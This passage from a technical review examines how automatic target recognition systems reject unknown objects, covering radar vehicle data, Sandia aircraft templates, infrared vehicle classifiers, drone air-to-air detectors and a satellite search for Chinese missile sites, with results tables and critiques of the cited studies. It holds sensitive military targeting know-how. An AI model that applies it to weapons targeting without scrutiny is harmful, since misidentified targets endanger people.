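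The 2023 paper's comparison may also overstate the conflict, because it sets known vehicles at 30 degrees against held-out vehicles at the standard angle. The radar's depression angle is always known, so a recognizer could use a lower cut-off at 30 degrees than at 15. The relevant scores would then be those of unknown vehicles at 30 degrees, which may be lower still.

#### Gaps in the target library

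In newer data, a classifier without a rejection rule became less accurate as the radar's depression angle moved away from those used in training. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* used ATRNet-STAR, a radar data set of 40 civilian vehicle models at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. With training fixed at 230 images per vehicle model, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90% at the training angles. It averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

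The study then simulated a library with gaps. All 40 models had training images at one angle, but only 30 also had images at the test angle. The table gives the results for the ten models without them, averaged over different choices of the ten so that every model is included. One column gives, for comparison, the accuracy when no model had images at the test angle.

| Training angle | Test angle | Accuracy when no model has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing models when the other 30 have them | Missing models' images labeled as one of the other 30 |
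|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 15° | 45° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 15° | 60° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

Giving the network better data on some vehicles made it less accurate on the vehicles without such data. At the largest gap, about 98% of the wrong labels named one of the 30 models with images at the test angle. The study attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of a steep view as evidence for the models it had seen from steep angles. The network was 69% to 86% accurate on those 30 models, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

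The study tested no rejection rule and counted labels, not confidence scores, so a threshold or distance rule might have caught some of these errors. But the same mechanism could cause problems for a reject class. Suppose a developer has target images from a test range at 15 degrees and collects clutter and other vehicles on later flights at 45 degrees. Only the reject class would have training images at 45 degrees. If the network behaved like the one in the experiment, it would learn to associate steep views with "not a target" and reject library vehicles at that angle. Negatives should therefore cover the same range of angles as the targets, or the network may learn to recognize the flight conditions instead of the object.

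Known vehicles in new scenes cause a similar failure. In the same study, a network trained on vehicles in two simple ATRNet-STAR scenes was 97% accurate on held-out images from those scenes but 23% accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 31%. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was 17% accurate in the new scenes, and on the standard tests it relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did. Radar pretraining gave Inkawhich's classifier useful features from few examples, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will recognize a known vehicle in a new place.

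For angles, the study suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the network. The system compares the radar's current depression angle with those stored for each library type and refers the image to an analyst if the nearest is too far away. No experiment has tested the rule yet, but it separates views that the library doesn't cover from objects that it doesn't contain, which a single score mixes together. The rule can't help with camouflage, damage or new ground, which the flight data don't record, and a missile seeker has no analyst to consult.

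## Tests on cropped aerial and infrared images

Researchers have also tested rejection on aerial photographs and infrared images. In the simplest tests, the recognizer gets an image cropped around one candidate object and must either name the object or reject it. The crop usually comes from the data set's labels, so the object is centered and complete, which a detector in the field can't guarantee. Few of these tests include a reject class trained on real non-targets, and Sandia's work on aircraft comes closest to doing so.

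### Aircraft templates at Sandia

Bapst and colleagues wanted to recognize aircraft that they might never be able to photograph. They built one recognizer for the C-130 and then another for the P-3, and tested them on Google Earth images with a resolution of about 1 foot per pixel. They had 221 crops of the C-130 and 166 of the P-3. When one was the target, the other was a non-target, along with 15 crops of the Il-38, 737 of other aircraft, and 10 patches of background. Every crop had the same frame, which fitted the C-130. Smaller aircraft didn't fill it and airliners extended past its edges, and the team acknowledged that this created a bias in favor of the C-130.

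The software divides the frame into an 8-by-8 grid and measures, in each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of nine directions. These 576 numbers describe the outline of the aircraft. A template is the range of values these numbers take for one aircraft type, seen from above at a roughly known heading. To make a template without photographs, the team rendered one image of a computer model and produced 2,000 altered copies, shifted by up to 12 pixels, rotated by up to 5 degrees, rescaled by up to 10%, and blurred, with noise added. These alterations determine how much variation the template accepts. Too much rescaling would have erased the difference between the C-130, P-3 and Il-38, which have similar shapes but different sizes.

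The team's main scoring method, probabilistic fusion, uses only images of the target. For each feature $i$ it measures $z_i$, the distance from the template's average, and finds $F_i(z_i)$, the share of target images that lie closer to the average than that. It then adds up the evidence from all $N$ features:

$$S_f = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\big(1-F_i(z_i)\big).$$

A feature value farther out than in half of target images adds 0.69 to the total, and one farther out than in 99% adds 4.6. For real targets, each feature adds 1 on average, so 100 independent features give a total of about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An object farther out than 90% of targets on every feature would score 230, which is 13 standard deviations above the average. Correlated features provide less evidence. If the amounts they add have an average correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 33, and the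 same object is only 4 standard deviations above the average. Sandia's method widens the expected spread of totals to allow for correlation.

Probabilistic fusion is therefore a distance rule. A designer who trusts the template can choose what share of targets to lose, say 5%, and set the cut-off from the expected distribution of totals without collecting any non-targets. This worked with templates made from real photographs, because new photographs of the target had totals like those of the template images. It failed with rendered templates, because real C-130s scored so far from the rendered ones that a cut-off taken from the renderings would have rejected most real C-130s. Real targets still scored closer to the template than other aircraft did, but the team needed some real photographs of the target to set the cut-off.

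Neither kind of template could distinguish the P-3 from the Il-38. Bapst and colleagues suggest this may be acceptable in practice, because the two aircraft look alike even to people.

#### A classifier trained on other aircraft

The team compared the templates with support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained a one-class SVM only on the rendered targets. With the P-3 as the target, it gave real C-130s and real P-3s the same scores, so any cut-off would have accepted both at the same rate.

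The team trained a binary SVM to separate the rendered targets from real crops of other aircraft. They used part of their set of 737 crops for training and kept the rest for testing, along with the background patches and the look-alike aircraft. With only one target type in the library, the SVM's negative class is effectively a reject class. The 737 crops supply the seen negatives, and the look-alikes, which are other four-engine turboprops, are unseen confusers.

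The binary SVM separated the target from the miscellaneous aircraft better than the one-class SVM did, but the scores of the C-130, P-3 and Il-38 overlapped more. Training on negatives had helped with the kind of non-target in the training set but made the look-alikes harder to reject. Similarly, varied photographs had helped least with near relatives in the image benchmarks.

Another possible cause is the training set, in which every target was a rendering and every non-target was a photograph, so the classifier could succeed partly by telling renderings from photographs. Real targets scored on the non-target side of the boundary, which is consistent with this. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a reject class trained on photographs of both targets and non-targets.

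A third design, the Weibull-calibrated SVM, combined the one-class and binary SVMs. It first discarded any object that the one-class SVM scored too low. For the rest, it used the binary SVM's score to estimate the probability that the object belonged with the targets and the probability that it did not belong with the known non-targets, then multiplied the two. The first step should prevent the binary SVM from accepting objects arbitrarily far from the training examples. In the tests, the combined design improved only marginally on the binary SVM, and it did worse than the one-class SVM on some look-alikes. The first step also discarded some real targets, which no later cut-off could recover. Loosening that step brought those targets back but let in more unknown aircraft, until the combined design behaved like the binary SVM alone.

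All the methods rejected the miscellaneous aircraft very well, and probabilistic fusion beat the SVMs in most other comparisons. In their conference slides, Bapst and colleagues describe methods that measure closeness to a class, such as one-class SVMs and nearest neighbors, as generally unreliable, although their own best method also measures closeness.

The test set provides less evidence than its size suggests, because many of its images are altered copies of the same photograph and so are not independent. The team made up to 432 copies of each crop, which turned 15 Il-38 crops into 4,320 test images and 10 background patches into 670. With only 15 original Il-38 crops, accepting one gives an FPR of nearly 7%. The team also chose which features to use, and how many, by looking for the best separation between classes, so the non-targets influenced even the recognizers trained only on targets.

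### Where to find useful negatives

The Sandia team took its negatives from whatever other aircraft it could find at airports and military bases. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, compare ways of obtaining negatives and make recommendations for overhead and radar imagery. They divide open-set methods into those that need a suitable feature space to begin with and those that learn one. A suitable feature space is hard to find, so developers often have to learn one, and examples from outside the target classes can help.

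A controlled experiment on photographs shows that the source of the negatives matters. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied outlier exposure to two networks that classify the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The negatives were house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, or generated images designed to lie close to the CIFAR-100 classes. The test images came from Tiny-ImageNet, which supplied no training negatives. The generated images helped most and the house numbers least. This agrees with the earlier result that a digit network trained to reject letters also learned to reject photographs, but one trained to reject photographs did not learn to reject letters.

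By that reasoning, the Sandia team might have done better with fewer airliners and more four-engine turboprops among its negatives. But it had only 15 Il-38 crops, and the most useful negatives are often as scarce as the targets. A developer could render look-alikes from computer models instead, but these would differ from real aircraft just as the rendered targets did, and the developer would have to think of each look-alike in advance.

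### A binary classifier for each type

Another approach trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each target type in the library, using images of that type as positives and images of the other types as negatives. If the classifiers for tank, truck and carrier all return no, the recognizer rejects the object. The recognizer has no "not a target" class, and training it requires no images of non-targets such as barns or bulldozers.

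A shared reject class competes with the target types for one total probability. Binary classifiers don't compete, because each applies a sigmoid function to its own logit,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_c(x)}},$$

and the results need not add up to one. If an object has logits of −3 for tank and −4 for truck, softmax makes it a tank with a probability of 73%. The binary classifiers give 5% for tank and 2% for truck, so both refuse it. Logits of 3 and 3 give 95% for each, which marks the object as ambiguous, not unfamiliar.

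If each binary classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the same features, the classifiers together are limited to rejecting a single convex region of feature space, as a shared reject class is. Each classifier rejects everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the recognizer rejects only the objects that every classifier rejects. A reject class learns its region from examples of non-targets, while binary classifiers reject whatever none of them accepts. A developer can also add real non-targets to the negatives, so that each classifier learns its own boundary against them. The howitzer classifier can then focus on howitzers outside the library without also having to separate trees from tanks.

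When trained only on library types, an ideal binary classifier for tanks estimates the probability that an object is a tank, given that it is one of the library types. Softmax estimates the same quantity. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the group centered on 0 is tanks and the group centered on 4 is trucks, with a cut-off of 0.9. The tank classifier accepts everything below 1.45 and the truck classifier accepts everything above 2.55, so the recognizer rejects only the narrow strip between them. It still labels the object at −10 a tank with near certainty. Any advantage over a softmax threshold must therefore come from how real networks behave away from their training data, or from a change in the loss.

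A shared reject class trained on real non-targets has information that the library lacks. But the library types may be better negatives for some purposes, such as training a tank classifier to reject unlisted armored vehicles, because a personnel carrier resembles those vehicles more than a patch of forest does.

Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, tested two binary designs, a plain classifier and a category-aware version, on satellite photographs where the task was to tell ships from clutter. Both identified unfamiliar images better than OpenMax. They wanted to show an operator when to believe the classifier. The system had already learned clutter as a class, so the rejection rule served as a second check for images unlike either the ships or the clutter in training. The comparison with OpenMax does not show how many of the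 unfamiliar images the clutter class would have caught by itself.

### Infrared vehicles

Infrared tests of binary classifiers came before the neural-network versions. Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, used the Comanche data set of forward-looking infrared images. They classified its vehicles as wheeled vehicles, armored personnel carriers or tanks, and estimated whether each showed its front, rear, left or right side. They left one or more of the three classes out of training and used them as unknowns.

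Scherreik and Rigling compared ordinary SVMs with two that can reject an object. The 1-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues accepts only objects that fall in a slab of feature space between two parallel planes. The probabilistic open-set SVM converts the SVM's output into a probability for each class and sets a cut-off for each class from data. Scherreik and Rigling measured how well each method distinguished the classes and, separately, how well its cut-off worked, which helps to locate the cause of a failure. None of the three methods has a reject class trained on non-targets. Leaving out all the tanks is a coarse test, since a recognizer that can reject tanks as a group may still accept an unlisted tank when its library contains a similar one.

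#### One classifier per vehicle

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, by Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), contains the clearest test of binary classifiers in this field. They describe it as the first work on open-set classification for ATR, although the Comanche and Sandia studies came earlier. They used visible and mid-wave infrared images of military and civilian vehicles at 1 to 5 kilometers, from a public US Army collection distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). The images covered eight vehicle types: a pickup, a sport utility vehicle, and the BTR-70, BRDM-2, BMP-2, T-72, ZSU-23 and 2S3. They randomly chose five types as the library and used the other three as unknowns, repeating this for three random divisions with three runs of each.

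Their network has an ordinary classifier that picks the most likely type and a binary classifier for each type that checks the choice. If the checking classifier's probability is below 0.9, the system rejects the object. The binary classifiers learn from the loss

$$-\log p_y(x) - \min_{i\neq y}\log\big(1-p_i(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct type. The second term counts only the wrong type that the network finds most plausible. For a tank image with probabilities of 0.9 for tank, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for carrier, the loss is 0.11 for the tank plus 0.36 for the truck, and the carrier adds nothing. Safaei and colleagues chose this form because each type has far more negatives than positives, and training on all of them would skew the boundary. An additional term encourages the ordinary classifier to be confident about known vehicles.

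The table gives the results on images from 1, 2 and 3 kilometers combined. Accuracy is the share of test images handled correctly, and rejecting an unknown vehicle counts as correct. The last row shows the results with an ordinary loss that uses every negative in place of the special loss.

| Rule | AUROC, visible | AUROC, infrared | Accuracy, visible | Accuracy, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 94.7% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 78.1% |
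| Maximum logit | 91.7% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 93.9% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| Binary classifiers, special loss | 94.9% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Binary classifiers, ordinary loss | 90.7% | 91.6% | – | – |

The binary classifiers beat a softmax threshold by only 0.2 and 0.9 points of AUROC, less than the spread of 1 to 2 points between runs. With the ordinary loss, the classifiers did worse than the threshold, as one might expect if the two estimate the same probability.

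Accuracy improves more, by 5 to 8 points over the softmax threshold. But accuracy depends on the cut-off, and Safaei and colleagues give the cut-off only for their own method. If the eight types have equal numbers of test images, a recognizer that names every known vehicle correctly and never rejects anything would still score 62.5%.

The binary classifiers' AUROC fell with distance, from 98.6% at 1 kilometer to 92.0% at 3 kilometers on visible images, and from 96.3% to 87.5% on infrared ones. Camera resolution explains some of the drop. The infrared camera has a 3.4-degree field of view across 640 pixels, so a 7-meter vehicle seen from the side covers about 75 pixels at 1 kilometer and 25 at 3 kilometers. The team enlarged the crops to 224 pixels, but this doesn't restore the missing detail. At 3 kilometers the results also varied by 7 to 9 points between runs, and OpenMax was within a point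 of the binary classifiers.

None of the methods in these infrared and visible tests were trained on real non-targets. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the team included G-OpenMax, which is trained on generated examples of unknown objects. Its AUROC was 67.5%, compared with 67.7% for a softmax threshold and 73.6% for the binary classifiers.

#### A second network as a check

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) used the mid-wave infrared part of the same collection, with 11 types. They wanted to add rejection to a finished classifier without retraining it or collecting unknown objects. A second network, the detector, trains on the same images of known types, with a target output of 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others. For each type, the team records the average and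 standard deviation of the detector's output on held-out images. The system expresses a new object's output in standard deviations from that average, multiplies this score by the classifier's probability, and rejects the object if the result is too low.

Suppose the detector output for tanks averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the classifier assigns an object a 0.99 probability of being a tank but the detector output is 0.4, the object scores about −5, and a cut-off of −2 would reject it.

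The software can't have used the formula as printed. The formula selects the type with the largest product of probability and detector output, measured in standard deviations from that type's average, but these products can be negative. A real tank with an output of 0.85 is half a standard deviation below average and scores −0.5. If truck has a probability of 0.01 and a detector output 8.5 standard deviations below its own average, it scores −0.09, so the system would call the tank a truck. The accuracies Cuellar and colleagues report suggest that they took the type from the classifier and scored only that type.

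They compared their method with three others. The first is a carefully trained classifier with a softmax threshold. The second, class anchor clustering, trains the network to group each type tightly around a fixed center, then rejects objects by their distance from these centers. The third, adversarial reciprocal points, learns one point per type to represent everything unlike that type, and the version tested here also trains on generated images of possible unknowns. The table gives the AUROC for three divisions of the vehicles, and all methods used the same small network.

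| Known types | Unknown types | Softmax threshold | Anchor clustering | Reciprocal points | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S3, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR, BTR-70, D-20, MT-LB | Pickup, sport utility vehicle, T-72, ZSU-23 | 80% | 76% | 56% | 90% |
| Tracked vehicles | Wheeled vehicles | 53% | 67% | 61% | 79% |
| Wheeled vehicles | Tracked vehicles | 80% | 53% | 45% | 87% |

The two-network method beat the next-best method by 7 to 12 points in every row. In the second row, where the recognizer knew only tracked vehicles, a softmax threshold was close to chance, though it reached 80% in the other two tests. Swapping the known and unknown types had a similar effect on distance rules in Lee and Kim's radar tests. Safaei and colleagues divided the types at random, which would average over such cases and may partly explain why their softmax threshold did so much better on the same collection.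 Image size could also have contributed, because Cuellar and colleagues shrank every crop to 32 by 32 pixels, which discards more than half the pixels across a vehicle at 1 kilometer.

Systems that were better at rejecting unknown objects were not always better at naming known ones. In the last row, the two-network system named 70% of the known vehicles correctly, against 80% for anchor clustering and 76% for the softmax classifier. When Cuellar and colleagues replaced the small network with a larger one in the first test, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.8%, but the AUROC fell from 90% to 82%. They cite earlier work in which stronger classifiers were also better at rejecting unknown objects, but their result with the larger network is a counterexample.

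The reported gains on CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to interpret because the accuracy and AUROC have the same digits for all three competing methods, such as 78.13% and 0.7813. This looks like a copying error.

Even the best of these infrared results is modest at the false positive rates that matter for rare targets. If the scores of known and unknown vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, the two-network method would accept about 30%, 12% and 23% of known vehicles at 1% FPR in the three tests. The binary classifiers of Safaei and colleagues would accept about 40% in infrared at 1% FPR, and 11% at 0.045%, the FPR from the earlier example. These rough figures assume that every non-target is another vehicle. Neither study tested infrared clutter, such as hot patches of ground, which could be easier to reject than a vehicle or could expose a different weakness.

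Neither study trained a reject class on real vehicles outside the library. Cuellar and colleagues mention a method that adds an "others" output to each group of related classes, but they did not test it. Using their first division of the vehicles, a developer could train a reject class on the pickup and the sport utility vehicle and keep the T-72 and ZSU-23 as unseen confusers. The developer could then compare the classifier's CCR at a low FPR with that of the two-network method on the same images.

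## Detectors that scan whole scenes, flight tests and field updates

In the tests on crops, each picture was already centered on one object. An object detector has to find the objects as well as name them. It scores thousands of overlapping regions in every scene, and few contain a target, so most detectors learn from the start what to reject. Many have an explicit reject class called "background".

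### Where the background class comes from

Annotators draw a box around each object of a listed type in the training scenes. The training software compares candidate regions with these boxes, usually by dividing the area that region and box share by the total area they cover together. A region that scores above about one half is labeled with the object's type, and most of the others are labeled background. Every field, shed and unlisted truck in the scenes therefore supplies negative examples, so nobody has to collect them separately.

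This causes trouble when an object that matters has no box. A network trained with the usual loss learns how often each label occurs for each kind of region. Suppose annotators overlooked 30% of the tanks, the overlooked ones look like the rest, and all tanks count equally in training. For a clear view of a tank, the ideal network then gives "tank" a probability of 0.7 and "background" 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.8 would miss every tank.

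Vehicle types outside the target library can serve as training negatives without extra labeling. If a tank detector's training scenes contain unlabeled personnel carriers, for example, the network learns to ignore them. That is useful if the recognizer only has to reject carriers. But if the developer later adds carriers to the library, the network has to unlearn this, and the old scenes need new labels.

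A detector can mistake an unfamiliar object for background or for a known class. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) counted both errors in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They trained a detector on ordinary street scenes and tested it on three collections of images containing unexpected objects. They counted an object as found if the detector drew a box around it, whatever class it assigned.

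| Test pictures | Unexpected objects | Boxed under a known name | Left in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25% | 75% |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 29% | 71% |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 61% | 39% |

The last column gives the share of unseen objects that the background class rejected, which is correct for a target recognizer but dangerous for a self-driving car, because the car could hit something it never detected. The class rejected most of the small obstacles in RoadObstacle, so it covers more than the exact things in its training scenes. It did much worse on RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web and have different viewpoints and object sizes.

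### Detectors that name unseen objects

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by how they handle everything outside the library. Faster R-CNN and most other two-stage detectors use a softmax over the known classes plus background. RetinaNet uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, as do the infrared recognizers in the previous section. The YOLO family first gives each region an "objectness" score, which is supposed to measure whether it contains a known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that many unknown objects also score high, so the score works more like a detector of objects in general.

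They also report that detectors with a background class don't reject a region just because background has the highest probability. Background often has a higher probability than the correct class even for objects of known classes, so standard evaluations ignore which output is largest and treat each class probability separately. For example, if a region has probabilities of 0.5 for background, 0.4 for cow and 0.1 for horse, picking the largest output would reject it, but with a cut-off of 0.3 on each object class the detector reports a cow. The background class still affects what the network learns during training.

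Dhamija and colleagues ran detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes on pictures containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which is among those classes. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the same kind of detector labels a zebra as a horse with high confidence. Four-legged animals outside the training classes resemble the ones included, just as an unlisted armored vehicle resembles a listed one.

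Dhamija and colleagues argue that detectors also face the general problem that no data set can sample every kind of non-target, but the street-scene counts show that detectors often reject unseen objects anyway. Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. The usual tests count false positives but don't separate those caused by unseen objects from those caused by random background texture, so they overestimate performance in the field. Annotators also box only the listed classes, which makes it hard to know what else the training scenes contained. Dhamija and colleagues add a "mixed unknowns" category to deal with this.

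### An entropy rule for drones

Detectors on drones have to cope with both unfamiliar aircraft and cluttered backgrounds. In *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception*, Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) built a rejection rule for drones that must spot other aircraft. They used the Airborne Object Tracking data, which contains 164 hours of flight video and was released by Amazon Prime Air for a 2021 challenge. Airplanes and helicopters were the known classes, and drones were the unseen class, absent from both training and validation.

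The rule works on top of a finished detector. The software collects the features of every airplane and helicopter that the detector finds in the training images and fits a bell curve (a Gaussian) to each class. For a new detection with features $e$, it computes how probable each class $y$ is under these curves, $q(y\mid e)$, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y q(y\mid e)\log q(y\mid e).$$

The system accepts the detection only if its top softmax score is high enough and $H$ is low enough. With two classes, $H$ runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 0.69, when both are equally probable. A 90% to 10% split gives 0.33.

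The entropy is computed from distances in feature space, but it measures ambiguity between classes. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with airplanes and helicopters in place of tanks and trucks, the rule would reject an object at 2, halfway between the two classes. The object at −10 would have an entropy of almost zero, so only the softmax score could reject it. Loukovitis and colleagues also tested a cut-off on the density of the bell curves, which would catch such an object.

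The table gives the AUROC for separating known aircraft from drones. Spectral normalization constrains the network's layers to help different images keep different features.

| Score | Ordinary network | With spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 87.5% | 91.6% |
| Softmax entropy | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Bell-curve density | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| Bell-curve entropy | 92.4% | 95.2% |
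| Joint rule | 92.9% | 98.2% |

With spectral normalization, the joint rule clearly performed best, and the density score, the only true distance rule in the table, performed worst. Without spectral normalization, plain softmax entropy beat the joint rule, which contradicts the paper's claim that the joint rule had the highest AUROC on both networks. These figures are somewhat flattering because the team shows each score in its best configuration, after discarding every detection with a top softmax score below 0.2. Without that step, one AUROC was 85% and the rest were below 76%.

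#### The flight test

The team then trained the detector on images with simulated bad weather, blur and sensor noise, and tested it on images from real flights. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. Here it covers the known classes.

| Detector and score | mAP | AUROC, unseen objects only | AUROC, background included |
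|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, softmax entropy | 40.7 | 79.8% | 83.7% |
| RT-DETR, joint rule | 39.3 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| RT-DETR with spectral normalization, joint rule | 41.1 | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| YOLOv5, its own score | 40.0 | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, bell curves | 35.9 | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The joint rule's AUROC fell from 98.2% in the earlier test to 87.4% in flight, and that of softmax entropy on the ordinary network fell from 93.9% to 79.8%. If the scores of known and unseen aircraft followed bell curves of equal width, the joint rule would keep about 24% of known aircraft at 1% FPR in flight, down from 74% in the earlier test. Loukovitis and colleagues attribute the declines to changing light, cluttered backgrounds and sensor noise. They report a gain of up to 10% over YOLO detectors, but that comparison changes the detector as well as the rule. On the same detector without spectral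 normalization, the joint rule scored 6 points higher than softmax entropy.

In every row, the AUROC rose when the testers also counted background detections as non-targets, so background must have been easier to reject than the unseen objects.

### Separating unknown objects from background

A drone has to steer around an unknown object but can ignore a false detection in the background. With one reject class, it must treat both alike, so Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, trained a second, very small network to sort each detection into known object, unknown object or background. A detection counts as known if it matches a labeled object of a known class, unknown if it matches an object of any other class, and background if it matches nothing. The network trains on an ordinary processor in under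 two minutes.

Its inputs are the signals that a rule would otherwise threshold one at a time. To measure what each signal adds, the team first trained versions that only separated known from unknown. They used the flight data, which has two known classes, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 50 classes treated as known and 30 as unknown.

| Inputs to the small network | AUROC, flights | AUROC, COCO |
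|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score and both entropies | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| The same, plus two density scores | 88.9% | 78.8% |
| Top score, both entropies, and the full lists of logits and class likelihoods | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| All of them | 89.7% | 89.4% |

The density scores added nothing useful by themselves. The full lists added more than 10 points on COCO but almost nothing on the flights, probably because a list of two numbers holds little more than a summary score, while a list of 50 forms a distinctive pattern, as in OpenMax. A recognizer with three vehicle types would be closer to the flight case.

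In the flight tests, the small network separated known from unknown objects better than the joint rule did, 89.7% against 87.4%. When background counted as unknown, the two tied at 88.7%, and the small network's mAP was 2 points lower.

The gain was larger for the three-way decision between background, unknown objects and known objects. The simplest alternative sets two cut-offs on one score and labels anything below both as background, anything between them as unknown and anything above both as known. This assumes that unknown objects always have middling scores. Averaged over the three pairs of categories, the small network's AUROC was 91% on the flights and 89% on COCO, compared with 86% and 64% for two cut-offs on the detector's own score.

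#### Drones among the training negatives

The small network had drones from the flight data among its training examples, so these results are for a kind of negative it had already seen. Loukovitis and colleagues also tested the case where a developer has no such examples. They used substitute negatives to train the network to separate known from unknown objects, then ran it on the real flights.

| Source of the unknown objects in training | AUROC on flights |
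|---|---|
| Drones from the flight data | 89.7% |
| Random detections from COCO | 86.7% |
| Artificial features, away from known objects and background | 83.5% |
| An unrelated collection of drone images | 82.3% |
| None (the joint rule) | 87.4% |

Every substitute did worse than the joint rule, which needs no training negatives. The unrelated drone images did worst, even though they showed the right kind of object. The collection conditions evidently matter, as well as what the negatives show.

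The three-way version trained on COCO detections had an AUROC of 95.7% for known objects against background, 95.1% for unknown objects against background, and only 72.2% for known against unknown objects. The network had learned to recognize clutter but was much worse at recognizing novelty.

A single reject class can hide a gap like this. If nine in ten non-targets are background and one in ten is an unknown object, the AUROC for the two kinds together is about 93%, and a tester who saw only that figure would miss the 72% for unknown objects. A recognizer with separate outputs for the two kinds can still add their probabilities when it only has to withhold a target name, but one trained with a single output can't divide its probability afterwards. Training separate outputs requires labeled examples of unknown objects, and the flight results suggest that those examples have to come from the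 same conditions as the field data.

### Synthetic outliers in training scenes

Loukovitis and colleagues propose generating realistic pictures of unknown objects to close this gap. Ilyas and colleagues did this for street scenes. They asked ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual on a street, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint 90 kinds of them into real street photographs, either in place of a road user or on empty road. A second detector, Grounding DINO, checked whether each object had appeared and drew a tight box around it. In the resulting 10,702 pictures, 16% of the labeled objects were artificial outliers. Ilyas and colleagues then retrained ordinary detectors with one extra class for unknown objects.

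The share of unexpected objects the detector found, its recall, rose from 25% to 85% on RoadObstacle and from 29% to 65% on LostAndFound, but fell from 61% to 57% on RoadAnomaly. False reports of unknown objects remained common. There were 471 on RoadObstacle, compared with 474 correct reports, and on the other two collections false reports outnumbered correct ones by two or three to one. In a separate comparison, the extra class lowered mAP on the known classes from 40.8 to 38.8, with the largest losses among rarer classes such as bicycles and trailers.

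The paper on Dream-Box, an earlier method, argued that a single extra class for unknown objects may not generalize. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by removing the 20 kinds of painted object that also occur in the test pictures. With one detector, average precision on unknown objects fell by at most 1.5 points. With another, it fell by 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it fell by 4.1 when they removed 20 kinds that never occur in the tests. The number and variety of outliers apparently mattered more than whether they matched the test objects.

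This is good evidence that an extra class can generalize to new kinds of object, but it is weaker evidence for target recognition. The detectors started from networks pretrained on large labeled collections of everyday objects, so the networks had already seen most of the "new" kinds. A penguin on a road is also much easier to tell from a car than one type of howitzer is from another.

Dang, Cai and colleagues (2025) address a problem closer to ATR in *Edge Information Extraction Based Open-Set Airplane Detection in Remote Sensing Images*. Their method uses edges in optical and radar scenes to find probable aircraft that have no label, then trains the detector to treat them as unknown objects instead of background. They report finding many more unseen aircraft types than earlier methods while still detecting the known ones well.

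### Searching for missile sites

Large searches show how many false alarms a reject class leaves on real terrain. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained a network to sort satellite image patches, 256 meters on a side, into "missile site" and "not a missile site". They had 94 sites in China, all outside the area they planned to search. For negatives, they took patches 5 kilometers north, south, east and west of each site, 376 in all, which is an easy way to get similar land cover. Rotating, mirroring and shifting the patches produced about 4.5 million training images.

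In cross-validation, the network accepted 0.3% of held-out negatives (about one patch in 376) at a cut-off of 50%. The search used a stricter cut-off of 99%, for which Marcum and colleagues give a false positive rate of 1.6%. That can't be a false positive rate in the usual sense, because raising the cut-off never increases the number of negatives accepted.

The search itself gave a better measure of the false positive rate. The network scanned 88,643 square kilometers of southeastern China in 19.7 million overlapping patches and reported 9,278 of them. Its false positive rate was therefore at most 0.047%, close to the 0.045% needed in the earlier example with one target among 2,000 candidates. But missile sites were far rarer than targets in that example, with only 16 in the area, or about one for every 85,000 non-overlapping patches. After software grouped neighboring detections, 2,079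 candidate sites remained, of which 15, or less than 1%, were real.

Four novices and two experienced reviewers then checked the candidates. The novices took 42 minutes on average, or just over a second per candidate, and made at most one false identification each. The experienced reviewers made none. The novices found between 11 and 15 of the 16 sites, and their overall accuracy matched that of three more experienced students who had searched the images by eye for an average of 60 hours. Every reviewer missed one site because the grouping software had deleted it. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but no neighboring patch had triggered a detection.

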